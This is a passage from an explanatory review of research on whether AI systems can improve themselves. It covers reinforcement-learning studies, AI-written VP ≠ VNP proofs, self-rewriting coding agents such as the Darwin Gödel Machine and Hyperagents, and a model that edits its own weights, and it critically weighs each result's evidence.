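Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replied in *ProRL* that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few subjects. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, using methods meant to keep its answers varied. The trained model solved some tasks that the original had failed in every attempt, and the gains were largest where the original was weakest.

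The two results are compatible, because short training on familiar problems can narrow a model's answers while longer training on varied problems teaches it something new. *ProRL* also relied on problems and checks that people had prepared, so it is better evidence about reinforcement learning than about self-generated practice. With enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct proof, so showing that a model could already solve a problem is informative only if the number of attempts is practical.

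### The proofs of late 2026

The strongest evidence that AI can do more than repeat known solutions comes from mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that on November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas look alike, but the proofs show that only the determinant can be calculated with a number of additions and multiplications that grows polynomially with the size of the table. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

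No model could have copied this result from its training data, because nobody had proved it before. The proof is therefore evidence against the view that a system can do only what people have already shown it. It also counts against the narrow reading of Yue and colleagues' finding, in which a model only repeats solutions it could already find easily. The result doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. Measuring that would require giving the same problem to the models as they were just after pretraining.

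The proof also does not show that either model kept learning. A model with frozen weights can reach an original result and then start the next problem with the same abilities as before. Only a reset test on a related open problem could show whether its notes from the first problem helped. A company could train its next model on the finished proof, and that model might be better at mathematics, but the improvement would depend on people starting another training run.

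Lean can check a proof however advanced it is, so mathematics comes closer than most subjects to the conditions AlphaZero had. But Lean can't determine which theorems are worth proving, and a system that practised on its own theorems could end up practising on correct but trivial ones.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent can also practise by changing its own harness and testing the result. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and others introduced in 2025, begins with one coding agent. The agent edits its own code to produce a new version, which the system tests on programming tasks. Working versions go into an archive, and any of them can become the parent of later versions. Because the archive includes weaker versions, the search can return to an idea that becomes useful only later.

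On Polyglot, a test of programming in several languages, this process raised the agent's score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying language model stayed frozen, and so did the procedure that examined past results and wrote instructions for the next change. People had designed that procedure for coding. Without changes, the system had a median score of zero both at predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and at designing rewards for training a simulated robot.

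In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues let the agents rewrite that procedure too. The new system scored 0.710 on the paper task and 0.372 on the robot task. The older system scored 0.590 and 0.348 after people had adapted it to each task, but the differences were not statistically significant. On Polyglot, the new system's score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%.

The rise from zero on the paper task is partly misleading, because the first agent failed to give its decisions in the required format. A better comparison is a human-built reviewing agent, which scored 0.630.

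Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the system had become better at making improvements. They took agents from the paper and robot tasks and gave them a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each agent has one part that does the task and another that edits the code. The researchers carried over one part, both or neither, kept the editing part fixed, and measured the improvement after 50 rounds:

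| Carried over from the earlier jobs | Median improvement in grading score |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.000 |
| The part that does the task | 0.100 |
| The part that edits the code | 0.620 |
| Both parts | 0.630 |

This is unusually direct evidence of a system getting better at improving itself. In the earlier runs, the agents had written code to track scores across versions and built a memory to record why changes had worked or failed. In one note, an agent recorded that a recent version had become too lenient and was accepting 94% of papers. These tools also helped with grading mathematics, although nobody had designed them for that.

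The advantage may be mainly speed. When the editing part could also keep changing, a system that started afresh reached 0.610 after 200 rounds and one that started with the earlier agents reached 0.640, a difference that was not significant. The starting agent scored zero in grading because of its output format, so some of the gain in the table came from fixing that. The language model, the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have shown improvement that speeds itself up or continues without limit.

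Other versions let agents learn from each other's changes. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, from 20.0% to 71.0%. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 56.7%. But after 20 of the 30 rounds, the researchers replaced the main language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both systems had a switch like this, so the comparison is fair, but the agents' changes to their own code can't explain the whole rise.

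In *The View from Nowhere*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) kept the same models throughout. After ten rounds, their agents reached 72.1% on 200 SWE-bench tasks and 96.7% on Polyglot. Much of each test consisted of tasks the agents had not used while evolving.

Researchers have noticed that a group of agents often solves more tasks than its best member does. In one run of the group-evolving method on 60 tasks, the best agent could not solve nine that at least one other agent had solved. This gap resembles the one between pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass@1, the chance that a single attempt does. Part of the best agent's apparent growth may therefore come from collecting abilities that were already spread across the group.

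Such improvements can be ordinary. In their experiment, 10 of 17 attempts at one task ended without any code to submit. The agent could finish without checking whether it had produced an answer, so its next version added that check and a limited number of repair attempts.

### A model that edits its own weights

In all these agents, the language model's weights stayed fixed. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, reports an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights could change them itself. The researchers blocked gradient descent, so the model had to write code that altered particular weights.

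At the start of each session, the model received its own graded answers to 256 practice math problems, with a summary of how many answers had run out of space and how often the finished ones were right. It could read its weights, examine its hidden states, and run up to 20 comparisons of edited and unedited versions on practice problems. People also gave it a few helper functions, including one for weakening a chosen direction in a layer's output. Before the model submitted an edit, the researchers' software tested the edit on practice problems hidden from the model, and the model then decided whether to submit it.

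In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five times. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. It changed one setting in all 48 layers of a certain type. According to the model's explanation, this made the layers forget earlier text faster and kept long reasoning from getting stuck.

The share of answers that ran out of space fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. Dividing the correct answers by the finished ones gives the accuracy on answers the model completed:

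Before: 57.2 ÷ (100 − 33.6) = 86.1%

After: 63.8 ÷ (100 − 26.1) = 86.3%

Finished answers were thus right about as often as before, and nearly all of the gain came from the model finishing more answers. In one example, the original model repeated a sentence 549 times and never gave an answer. Finishing more answers makes the model more useful, but it gives little reason to think the model learned any new mathematics. A higher length limit might have produced some of the same gain, since most unfinished answers were not stuck in loops.

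The three edits submitted over the eight sessions scored 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%, in that order. Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy only rose, but every session started from the original weights and the sessions differed only in a random seed, so no edit built on an earlier one. Three unequal scores would appear in rising order by chance one time in six.

In the repair experiment, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with strong random noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy on new problems to zero. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupted, diagnosed the damage. It found that the largest weight in one matrix was 1,397 times the typical size, and it capped extreme weights in that matrix and 19 others. The copy's accuracy rose to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the intact model. On image problems, which the model had not used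 to find the repair, the copy's accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the intact model.

Capping only the matrix the model had identified would have brought accuracy on the mathematics problems back to 55.0%, so the model diagnosed the damage better than it repaired it. The repair restored abilities the model had before the damage, without adding to them. That is still more than Dohare and colleagues' original networks could do, since they could not revive their own dormant units.

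Smaller models from the same family did worse with the same tools. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, and the 4-billion-weight model withdrew its edits after finding in its own tests that they ruined its performance. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Larger models might do better than the 27-billion-weight one, but Fan and colleagues left two more direct tests of continued growth for later. In one, an edited model would run the next session on itself. In the other, feedback from an environment would replace the graded answers.
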